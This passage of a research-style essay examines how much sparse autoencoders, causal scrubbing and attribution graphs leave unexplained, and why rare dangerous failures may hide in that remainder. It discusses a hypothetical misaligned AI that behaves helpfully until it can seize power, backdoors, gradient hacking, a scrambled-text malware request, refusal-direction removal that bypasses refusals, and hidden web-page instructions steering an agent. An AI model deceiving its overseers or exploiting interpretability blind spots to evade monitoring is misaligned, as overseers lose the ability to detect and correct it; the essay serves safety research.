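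One percent is a high rate for a serious failure. To guarantee that no more than 1 input in 10,000 is off by 10 nats or more, the mean must be at most 0.001 nats, and for 1 in a million it must be at most 0.00001. Real SAEs probably spread the divergence more evenly across inputs than the worst case assumes, and a researcher can measure the tail directly by recording the divergence on every test input. But those measurements cover only the test inputs, and the mean in Markov's inequality is the true mean over the inputs the model will receive in use.

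A formal guarantee about SAEs runs into the same limits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derived an upper bound on a model's average loss that goes by way of its SAE. The bound adds up three measured quantities and an allowance for sampling error:

- the average loss of the model with the SAE inserted, using only features that were active in an earlier calibration sample
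- the average gap between the original model's loss and its loss with the SAE
- a penalty for new inputs that need features outside that sample

The paper calls the bound informative if it is lower than the loss from assigning every token equal probability. The bound met this standard for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, but the standard is a low bar, and the guarantee covers the mean loss over one distribution of text.

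They define the loss gap for each sequence separately and take its absolute value, so Markov's inequality would apply to it. But the mean gap is hard to estimate precisely enough, because their sampling allowance shrinks only with the square root of the number of sequences. If the gap on a single sequence can be as large as 20 bits, which is about right for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens with light smoothing, reducing the allowance to 0.001 bits at 95 percent confidence takes about a billion test sequences. A sharper inequality could reduce that number, but the result would still apply only to sequences drawn from the same source as the test.

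### A system that defects only when it matters

The failure in the rare-token example contributes slightly to the average, but Vojta Kovarik describes one that contributes nothing. In his example, a misaligned superintelligence X pretends to be a helpful assistant A and acts exactly as A would except when it could take over the world. The explanation "X is behaving as A" then accounts for 100 percent of the loss on any test that contains no such opportunity, even though using X is fatal.

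One way around this, according to Kovarik, is to deploy the explanation in place of the system, since A itself is harmless. Otherwise, the explanation would have to cover the inputs that matter. Nobody can tell in advance which inputs those are, so for this purpose the score would be useful only if it reached 100 percent on all possible inputs. Kovarik first argued that the share of loss explained is a bad measure of interpretability, but after some discussion claimed only that it is not enough to give guarantees.

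One reply in that discussion objects that "X is behaving as A" is not the kind of explanation interpretability researchers want, because it describes what X outputs but not how X produces it. According to the reply, anyone who could explain 99.9 percent of a model's loss in terms people understand, and check that the explanation matches the model's computation, would probably understand almost everything of interest that the model learned in training. In the usual stories about deceptive AI, the system reasons about its deception on a fairly large share of inputs, so an account of its ordinary behavior would have to include that reasoning.

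The reply also concedes that people might still die because the crucial part lay in the last 0.1 percent, or because something other than ordinary training had put it there. Examples include a backdoor, which is a hidden response that someone planted in the model to be set off by a trigger, and gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training.

The disagreement is over whether the model's good behavior depends on its bad intentions. Suppose X answers a cooking question helpfully because it has worked out that helpfulness will earn it more trust and, later, more power. Its answer depends on that reasoning, so an explanation that omits the reasoning will fail to predict the answer. But suppose X has ordinary circuits for answering questions and a separate circuit that checks for a chance to take over. On ordinary inputs the separate circuit returns "no" and changes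 nothing, so an explanation that omits it loses no accuracy, even if the circuit is active on every input. Loss recovered reflects only the computations that affect the predictions in the test.

A high score for an SAE also falls far short of the condition in the reply, because the score counts features whether or not anyone understands them. Gao and colleagues tried to measure the difference in GPT-2 small. They explained each feature with short patterns of tokens that activate it, then ran the model with the features' real activity replaced by the activity these explanations predicted. At best, the model did better than a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, but most of the performance that the SAE had preserved was still unexplained. Explanations that went beyond short token patterns would presumably do better, but the gap shows how much stricter the condition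 is because it requires features to be "human-understandable".

### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

The reply's other requirement is a check that the explanation matches the computation. This refers to a method that Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced in 2022. Researchers write their explanation as a series of steps and state which part of the model performs each one. They then exchange activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that the exchange should make no difference.

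Suppose a model receives three numbers, and the proposed explanation is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks the second, and the output reports whether either check succeeded. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass A's check, so A's activation on one should work equally well on the other. The third number should not matter, so any component that depends only on it can receive its activation from a random input. The researchers make all the exchanges that the explanation allows at once and measure the loss, which should not change if the explanation is correct. They prefer exchanges to zero ablation because setting activations to zero puts the model into a state that ordinary inputs may never produce.

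Redwood Research used the method to test three claims about how a small transformer judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. One pair of claims recovered 88 percent of the model's performance, and another pair recovered 84 percent. All three together recovered 72 percent, because a more specific explanation permits more exchanges and so has more chances to fail. The team also studied how a second small model performs induction, which means continuing a repeated phrase the way it continued the first time. Their initial explanation recovered 35 percent of the performance, and a corrected one recovered 86 percent.

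The score also depends on the choice of baseline. For the parentheses, 0 percent was the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers, which is very high because the model is so confident. The explanation that scored 72 percent had a loss of 1.22 nats. Only 26 percent of the strings were balanced, and a program that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.57 nats, or a score of about 87 percent. The explanation was still informative, since the model remained overconfident after the exchanges and adjusting its confidence would probably have lowered the loss considerably. But the percentage alone doesn't show that the explanation had a higher loss than a constant guess.

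Causal scrubbing does not by itself answer Kovarik. The explanation "X is behaving as A" treats X as a single step, so it permits no exchanges inside X and passes automatically. The test is demanding only when the explanation is detailed. Even then, it can use only the inputs in its dataset, and Redwood Research notes that it cannot separate two features that always occur together there. If no input offers a chance to take over, "help the user" and "help the user unless a takeover is possible" have the same value on every input, and an explanation that substitutes one for the other will pass. The method can also accept an explanation that is incomplete. For example, if one circuit in a model applies a rule of thumb and another restrains it, ignoring the second can make the first seem to explain more than it does.

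Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, wrote in a later review that the work's main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research. He judged that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any non-toy model. Another commenter replied that researchers had used the method with decent success on toy models, including networks trained to do modular arithmetic. On either view, a validated explanation of 99.9 percent of a large model's loss was hypothetical, and SAE scores of 98 or 99 percent are not evidence that anyone is close to having one.

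### Features whose effects do not add up

Another limitation of loss recovered and FVU is that they measure the dictionary with all its active features in place. A failure model would use features individually, for example by adding up each one's estimated contribution to a harmful output. An SAE's decoder adds features together, but later layers are nonlinear, so the combined effect of two features may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

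In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), Ma, Mei and Sala tested how reliable such sums are. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed random subsets of them and recorded the effect on a specific behavior, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then fitted an additive model, which assigned each feature a fixed effect, and checked its predictions on subsets not used in the fitting. Across six behaviors in three language models, the predictions typically left 1.5 to 8 percent of the variation unexplained. The unexplained share was usually larger at earlier layers, reaching 32 percent for one task in Llama 3.1 8B.

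Steering, which adds features to change a model's behavior, gave much worse results. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions and measured accuracy on a set of exam questions. Predictions that added up each direction's separate effect missed 64 percent of the variation between combinations. Allowing for interactions between pairs of directions reduced this to 39 percent.

They also checked whether a low FVU indicates that the features' effects will add up. Using six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma 3 1B and three behaviors, they compared each prompt's FVU with two kinds of mistake in the additive predictions: getting the direction of change wrong, and picking the wrong subset as the one that most strengthens the behavior. The correlations were between −0.11 and 0.03, so FVU barely predicted the mistakes. The share of variation that the additive model missed correlated with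 the same mistakes at 0.20 to 0.43, but some correlation is expected because this share comes from the same predictions as the mistakes.

The experiment by Ma and colleagues concerns a gap that would remain even if an SAE's error were zero. If a failure requires two features together, adding up the risk from each could make it look unlikely, and neither a better reconstruction nor a higher loss recovered would reveal the mistake. Ma and colleagues left the SAE's error in place whenever they removed features, so the experiment does not show what happens when that error is missing.

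## The untraced parts of attribution graphs

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output, whereas loss recovered averages a rare failure together with thousands of ordinary predictions. Researchers could therefore take a prompt on which a model misbehaved and use the graph to ask which features led to the output. The third form of the remainder is the part of the answer that the graph leaves out. Error nodes represent some of this missing part and at least show how large it is. The rest, such as why the model attended to one word and ignored another, does not appear in the graph.

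### Building a graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues published the attribution graph method in March 2025. It starts from a trained cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which uses sparse features to predict the output of every MLP in a model. Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a "replacement model", which keeps the original attention layers.

The replacement model is a rough copy of the original model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest CLT had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. With this CLT in place, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Including easier tokens would probably have raised the match rate, while including the original's mistakes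 might have lowered it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7 percent. Errors also accumulate, because a small error in one layer's output affects the input to every later layer.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on it and use the results to correct the replacement model in three ways:

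- They record how much each token position draws on every other position, and hold these attention patterns fixed.
- They also fix the normalization denominators, the numbers by which the model divides its activations to keep them at a steady scale.
- They subtract the CLT's prediction from each MLP's true output and add the difference back as a constant vector. Each of these vectors becomes an error node, one for every layer and token position.

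The graph's other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likely output tokens. With attention and normalization fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, so an edge's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input, which determines whether the feature becomes active. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a final pruning step removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output.

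*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". A weaker shortcut runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the real model and activated "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

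### Why the match is exact

On the prompt it was built for, the corrected replacement model exactly reproduces every activation and output of the original model, but this is no evidence that the CLT's features explain anything. The match is exact because the error nodes contain whatever the CLT got wrong. If every feature in the CLT were switched off, the error nodes would carry the entire output of every MLP, and the match would still be exact.

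The error vectors are also specific to one prompt. If a user changes one word, the activations and errors change, but the graph gives no way to calculate the new errors because error nodes have no inputs. The CLT's encoder can, however, compute a feature's activation on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. A failure model has to predict behavior on new prompts, so it can use the features in a graph but not the error nodes.

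Even the features involved in a step can vary between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had split what looks like the single step of saying "during" into several narrower features, and larger CLTs tended to split such steps more finely. A mechanism found on one failing prompt might therefore involve different features on another.

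### Completeness and replacement

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores that measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define both formally in *Cross-Layer TopK*. The calculation ignores each edge's sign and rescales the edges into each node to sum to 1.

Imagine walking backward through the graph from the output. At each node, the walker picks one of the inputs at random, with a probability equal to its share. The walk ends at a prompt token or an error node, since neither has inputs. The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token. The completeness score is the share of steps, over many walks, that do not lead to an error node. In symbols,

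completeness = Σ Bᵥfᵥ / Σ Bᵥ

where fᵥ is the share of node v's input that comes from tokens and features, and Bᵥ is the node's total influence on the output. The sums run over all active features and the output itself, which has a B of 1.

Suppose the graph for the Dallas question were a simple chain:

"Dallas" token → "Texas" feature → "say Austin" feature → "Austin" output

Each of the last three nodes gets 90 percent of its input from the node before it and 10 percent from an error node. Every fᵥ is 0.90, so completeness is 0.90. But a backward walk reaches the "Dallas" token only if none of its three steps lands on an error node, so the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The other 27 percent of the influence on the answer starts in error nodes. With ten such steps, completeness would still be 0.90, but the replacement score would fall to 0.35.

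In a real example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph built from a CLT for one sentence about a patent office had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph built from separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. The average length of a backward walk is (1 − replacement) / (1 − completeness), or about 2.0 steps for the CLT and 2.9 for the separate transcoders. CLT graphs have shorter paths because one feature can write to many layers, which leaves fewer places for an error to enter.

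In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues reported results for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. Their best CLT averaged 0.902 on completeness and 0.617 on replacement over 100 prompts. By the same formula, a typical walk takes about four steps. Roughly one step in ten leads to an error node, and 38 percent of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. Three other CLT designs scored between 0.577 and 0.589 on replacement.

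These averages, including the 38 percent, cover only prompts where the model predicted the true next token. Zhuo and colleagues did not measure whether the share is higher when a model fails.

A design can also score higher despite a larger reconstruction error. One of the four designs left 32 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27 percent for the best one, but had the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more routes that avoid error nodes. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in GPT-2. They trained a set of transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly too, from 0.723 to 0.705.

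Because both scores ignore signs, they can also understate how much an error node matters. Suppose a feature that leads the model to comply with a request gets +6 from "request for code" features, −6 from "harmful request" features and +1 from an error node. The named features supply 12 of the 13 units of influence, or 92 percent. But they cancel out, so the feature is active only because of the error node.

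### A refusal with no visible origin

Error nodes can hide almost everything of interest on an unusual prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked for malicious software in a message with scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refused. In the graph, refusal-related features were active on the tokens that open the assistant's reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what in the message had triggered the refusal. This did not surprise them, since the CLT is likely to predict activity poorly on text so unlike a typical prompt.

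The refusal originated in the unexplained part of the graph, because the influence came through error nodes. A monitor could still have read the refusal features, which were active. If the model had complied, a monitor might have had only the absence of those features to go on. A safety-relevant decision can therefore start in the error nodes, but one prompt is not enough to establish how often this happens.

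Other reports suggest that graphs often explain little. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases error nodes are too common for researchers to trace the important circuits. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is a rough judgment, and error nodes are only one reason graphs fell short on the rest. Their published examples are the successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic acknowledges that this is true even for short, simple prompts.

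A missing feature can also make it hard to tell whether a mechanism exists. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends in it, but they saw features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, either the model had not planned the rhyme or the CLT had no feature for the planned word. An auditor who searched for a plan to deceive and found none would face the same ambiguity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a safety case could treat their methods' failure to find a problem as only modest evidence that a model is safe.

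### Removing the error nodes

Attribution graphs show how much influence comes from error nodes but not what would happen without them. An earlier method, sparse feature circuits, lets researchers test this more directly. Marks and others built these circuits from SAEs on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs at every layer, with an error node for each SAE.

One of their tasks was to choose the right verb after a distracting clause. In "The keys that the man holds", the next verb must agree with "keys" and not with "man". The score m is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. To test a circuit, researchers replace every node outside it with that node's average activation over the dataset. They then calculate

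faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m_model is the score of the full model and m_empty is the score when every node has its average activation. A circuit that matches the full model has a faithfulness of 1, and one that does no better than the averages has a faithfulness of 0.

Marks and others found that removing the error nodes in the residual stream did much more damage than removing those at the MLP and attention outputs. This fits the finding in *Gemma Scope* that errors in the residual stream do the most harm.

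A team at AI Safety Camp, a research program, repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B and found the same difference. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833, but many individual sentences scored far below 0 or above 1. Most of these extreme scores occurred when the model gave the two verbs similar probabilities, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. For example, if m_model is 0.5, m_empty is 0.4 and m_circuit is 0.9, faithfulness is 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. A few scores that high can raise a mediocre average enough to make it look good.

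The team then kept only the 16,433 sentences, out of 50,538, on which the model strongly preferred the correct verb. Mean faithfulness fell to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the others, so the average described neither group. This shows that a circuit with a respectable average can be useless for a large share of the cases it is meant to explain. The drop does not show that the original results were inflated, because the team had selected nodes by a method that needs less compute than the main one used by Marks and others.

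In another experiment, the team removed only the residual-stream error nodes at the last token before the verb, in all but the final two layers. Faithfulness dropped to 0.13, so the model lost most of its preference for the correct verb. When they reset just the top 25 features in each of layers 18 and 19 to their original values, faithfulness rose to about 0.8. This suggests that much of the information in the errors passes into named features later in the model. A monitor that read those features could detect the outcome even if the earlier steps were unexplained.

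Removing errors may also do damage simply by putting the model into a state it never normally enters. But when the team swapped in the error vectors from a sentence that needed the other verb form, the model's preference shifted toward that form, which suggests that the vectors contain information about the particular sentence. Subject-verb agreement is one of the most common patterns in English, so error nodes can be essential to ordinary behavior as well as to responses to strange prompts.

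### Attention

When researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, they can trace what information moved between tokens, but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. In the graph, the model answers "B" because of features active on the tokens that follow option B, but the graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. In a separate investigation, they found three features that appear to mark correct answers and play a crucial role, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. They describe graphs as essentially useless in many cases where the main step happens in attention.

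Neither score reflects this gap. An edge that passes through a fixed attention pattern counts as fully explained if it starts at a feature, so a graph can have no error nodes and still omit the attention computation that determined the answer. Suppose an AI agent reads a web page and follows an instruction hidden there instead of the user's. A graph might trace the agent's action back to the words on the page without showing why the agent attended to them rather than to the user's instruction.

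Later work has closed part of the gap. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported a practical way to study what information attention moves and between which positions. They trained transcoders whose features can combine the patterns of several attention heads, the units within a layer that each move information separately. When they limited each feature to a single head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that a single act of attention is often spread over several heads, much as a concept can be spread over several neurons.

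Jermyn and colleagues said the main remaining problem was explaining why models attend where they do. They tried to reconstruct attention patterns from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. With simple features, they struggled to get the error below about 25 percent without using too many features at once. About a thousand features for continuing repeated patterns accounted for nearly all of what the reconstruction captured, and adding more did not improve it.

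The research group OpenMOSS has since added attention features to the graphs. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, now generates these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. For each attention feature, users can see which features, alone or in pairs, led the model to attend to a given token. But attention features replace attention with an approximation, so they introduce their own reconstruction error.

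### Inactive and pruned features

A graph contains only active features, although a behavior can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when it responds to a user. Features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress them. When a name activates the familiar-person features but the model has little information about the person, this suppression can lead it to make up an answer. The graph of that answer leaves out the "can't answer" features because they are inactive, even though their suppression led to the answer.

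Ameisen and colleagues found the missing features by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. They focused on features active on at least one prompt of each pair. This method works if researchers already know which comparison to make. But a CLT has tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt, and researchers have no general way to tell which matter. Explaining why a model failed to refuse a harmful request may pose the same problem. A larger dictionary would not solve it, since the existing one may already contain the relevant features.

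Pruning leaves out active features as well. With the default settings, it removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behavior that the graph explains by about 20 percent. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

These scores count the influence of pruned nodes as error. Unlike true errors, pruned features have activations and possible labels, and researchers can restore them by pruning less. So the remainder in a published graph depends partly on how much detail the researchers thought readers could take in. Published diagrams usually simplify the graph further by showing selected groups of features. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behavior these diagrams explain.

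### Shortcuts with no error

A CLT can reconstruct every MLP output perfectly and still describe the wrong computation. Researchers demonstrated this in 2026 with a tiny hand-wired network. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and returns "true" if a ≠ b and c ≠ d. The first layer checks each pair for a difference, and the second layer combines the results.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but never activated a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features recognized particular combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. Because this CLT has no reconstruction error, its graph would score perfectly on completeness and replacement, but it would omit the second step, which the real network needs.

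CLT training encourages such shortcuts. The training penalty depends on the length of everything a feature writes, combined into one vector. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers instead of one, this length only doubles, since √4 = 2. Using a separate feature at each of the four layers would roughly quadruple the penalty. A single early feature that writes to many layers therefore gets a lower penalty than a faithful sequence of steps.

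Larger models show some signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found that a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers across layers. The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B-Base had the most active features in the middle layers, where reconstruction is hardest. But in the last layer it averaged fewer than one active feature per token, because features from earlier layers had already supplied part of that layer's output.

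The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same behavior. When Gemma 2 2B recites a common software license, a graph built from separate transcoders includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which are also active on a license the researchers made up. A CLT graph looks more like pure memorization. Nobody knows which explanation is right, but they lead to different predictions about how the model would handle an altered license. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids learned features by tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons.

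### Predicting the effect of a change

Because shortcuts may not show up as error, researchers test graphs by changing a feature in the real model and checking whether the effects match the graph's prediction. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured the effect on the features it influences. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, so the graphs are a useful guide to which connections matter most.

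Some of this agreement may come from the design of the experiments. With attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on another feature is almost certain to match the graph, because the edge between them is a calculation of that effect. Checking whether a change passes correctly through several steps is a harder test. The researchers also often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original activation before the model's answer changed. They suspect the features capture only part of the mechanisms they belong to.

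A broader test made the same change to the corrected replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, even a predicted effect of the best possible length would have a squared error equal to 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent, of the squared length of the original model's effect. Over further layers, the predicted direction gradually got worse, and the predicted size could become very inaccurate.

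The size of an effect matters for predicting failures because a small effect may leave a model's refusal in place while a larger one overturns it. A graph that gives only the direction can show which features work against the refusal, but not how strongly they must be active before the model complies. Larger dictionaries had smaller reconstruction errors, but they predicted direction slightly less accurately and made larger errors in predicting size.

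## Why rare failures might fall into the remainder

Models use some of the remainder, but that does not mean failures depend on it more than ordinary behavior does. The argument that they do has three premises: dictionaries favor common features, dangerous behavior is rare in the data that dictionaries learn from, and optimization can use the unexplained part of a model.

### A claim that can turn out false

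Let R stand for the share of the causal influence on an output that runs through the remainder. In an attribution graph, R is 1 minus the replacement score. The claim that failures concentrate in the remainder then becomes:

average R on failing inputs > average R on matched ordinary inputs

In the graphs that Zhuo and colleagues built for Qwen3-8B-Base, R averaged about 0.38 on prompts where the model predicted the next token correctly. If R averaged 0.38 on matched failures too, the claim would be false for that model. If it averaged 0.57, the remainder's share would be 1.5 times as large in failures as in ordinary behavior.

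The inputs have to match because strange text raises the error whether or not anything dangerous happens. A fair test compares a request for malware in scrambled letters with a request for a recipe in scrambled letters. If R is equally high for both, the scrambling explains it. But if most failures happened on strange text, a failure model would still miss them, whatever the cause of the high R. The unmatched comparison therefore shows how much a failure model misses, and the matched one shows whether the dangerous behavior itself raises R.

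Researchers also need to collect the failures without using the dictionary, for example through tests graded on the model's outputs, to avoid biasing R. Searching for alarming features will mostly find failures that the features already cover, which makes R look too low, while studying only the failures that a feature-based monitor missed makes R look too high.

### Competition for slots

A dictionary has a fixed number of features, or slots. SAE training minimizes average error, so a slot is worth the squared error it saves when its feature is active, multiplied by how often the feature is active. Suppose two candidates compete for the last free slot. One divides a common concept more finely, and the other represents something rare but large:

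| Candidate | Active on | Error saved when active | Average saved per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer split of a common concept | 1 token in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Rare feature | 1 token in 10 million | 100 | 0.00001 |

Overall, the finer split saves 100 times as much as the rare feature, even though the rare feature saves 100 times as much whenever it is active. To match it, the rare feature would have to save 10,000 units each time.

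The SAE leaves out the rare feature because other candidates reduce the average loss more, not because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the penalty adds 2 units to the loss each time the feature is active. The feature still reduces the loss by 98 units on those tokens, so its average reduction falls only from 0.00001 to 0.0000098. The penalty applies only when the feature is active, so rarity reduces the average penalty and the average benefit by the same factor and cannot turn a net decrease in loss into a net increase. If the SAE had an unused slot, learning the feature would lower its loss.

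Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, put this competition into a formula. They assume that each slot serves a single feature and that features lie at right angles to each other. If feature i is active on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and receives nᵢ slots, the average loss is

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature when it is active, including the sparsity penalty. In the simplest case, a feature is either off or on at a fixed strength, and its loss is 1 without a slot and λ with one. A slot for feature i then lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ). The best dictionary with N slots contains exactly the N most common features.

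Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with an earlier result from Anthropic, whose researchers trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Chemical elements that appeared frequently in the training text almost always had their own features, while those that seldom appeared had none. As a rough rule, a concept that appeared once in N tokens was likely to get its own feature only once the dictionary had about N working features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need one about 80 times as large.

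In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah estimated how much such a dictionary leaves out. The dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, so the model might have at least 100 times as many features as the dictionary. Olah suggested that extremely rare features might be the vast majority, "although less important, since they're uncommon". They are less important for average performance, but not necessarily for safety.

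A larger dictionary might still miss rare features, even if it had enough slots for them. Some concepts vary continuously, such as the time of the week, which a model might represent as positions around a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of features divided the circle into shorter arcs. If common concepts can use up slots this way, added slots may represent those concepts in finer detail instead of capturing rare features.

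They worked out when this happens by assuming that the frequency of the ith most common feature falls as i^−(1+α) and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β when it receives n slots. If β is smaller than α, the number of distinct features in a dictionary of N slots grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 0.8, so ten times as many slots yield only about 6.3 times as many distinct features. In one simulation, one continuous feature took up so many slots that a dictionary with 100 million slots represented only 3 million features. Nobody knows α or β for a real language model, so Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice. When they used artificial features that also varied in strength, the SAEs stopped subdividing those features early, which suggests the problem may be mild.

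A more optimistic result comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are sums of a fixed set of true features, with only a few active at a time. Under further conditions, including the right sparsity, they prove that larger dictionaries recover more and more of these features, starting with the most common. A dictionary of m features is certain to recover feature i if

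pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant and T(m) is the combined frequency of all the features beyond the m most common. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, this guarantees a number of features proportional to the square root of m. A million slots would guarantee on the order of a thousand. Simulations by Peng and colleagues recovered far more than the theorem promises, but the guarantee does not extend to the rarest features in a dictionary, let alone those beyond it.

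Tests of the theory used two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had counterparts in every larger SAE, and more common features were more likely to persist. But frequency isn't the only factor in which features an SAE learns. If it were, two SAEs trained on the same data would learn the same features, but *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B from different random starting points shared only 30 percent of their 131,000 features.

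### What the training data leaves out

Competition for slots hides dangerous behavior only if that behavior is rare in the data researchers use to train the dictionary. They usually train on web text, or on conversations in which the model behaves well. Suppose a model produces some internal signal only when it is about to do something harmful, at one token in 10 million. The signal would appear about 40 times in a training set of 400 million tokens, and never if the data contained no harmful behavior.

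Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of training data matters for refusal in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 features and used the same settings and 400 million training tokens. They trained one on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

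Kissane and colleagues tested how well each SAE could rebuild the "refusal direction" from its features. Earlier researchers had found this direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing it from a model's activations stops the model from refusing. A single feature from the chat SAE rebuilt the direction better than 32 features from the Pile SAE. Removing that one feature's direction from the model bypassed refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

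The usual scores barely reflected this difference. On chat data, the Pile SAE recovered 95.1 percent of the loss and the chat SAE 96.2 percent. The gap in explained variance was somewhat larger, at 75.4 percent against 81.2 percent, but a safety team could not have told from either score that the Pile SAE had no clean feature for refusal.

The data even mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data, before the model had any chat training, rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so a dictionary trained on it would gain little from a feature for them. The Pile SAE's closest feature to the refusal direction seemed to respond to mentions of harm, such as the words "bomb" and "terrorists".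 The closest feature from the chat data responded at the end of a harmful request, just before the model refuses.

The same distinction complicates the premise that dangerous behavior is missing from the data. Web text is full of deception, betrayal and killer robots, so a dictionary trained on it will almost certainly contain features for those subjects. But the text lacks examples of the model itself deceiving someone. That gap matters if the model uses different features to deceive than to read about deception. In this one small model, the feature for reading about harm was a poor substitute for a refusal feature. But Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE of a single basic design on each dataset, and they warn that larger models and newer designs may behave differently.

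Later work supports the idea that a dictionary reflects its data. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that any two shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that a dictionary with a fixed number of slots, trained on broad data, captures only the most common patterns. Its SAEs, trained only on medical text, learned features that were more specific and easier to interpret than the medical features in Google's general-purpose SAEs. Kissane and colleagues cite work in which adding artificial text about bioweapons to the training data produced more features related to them.

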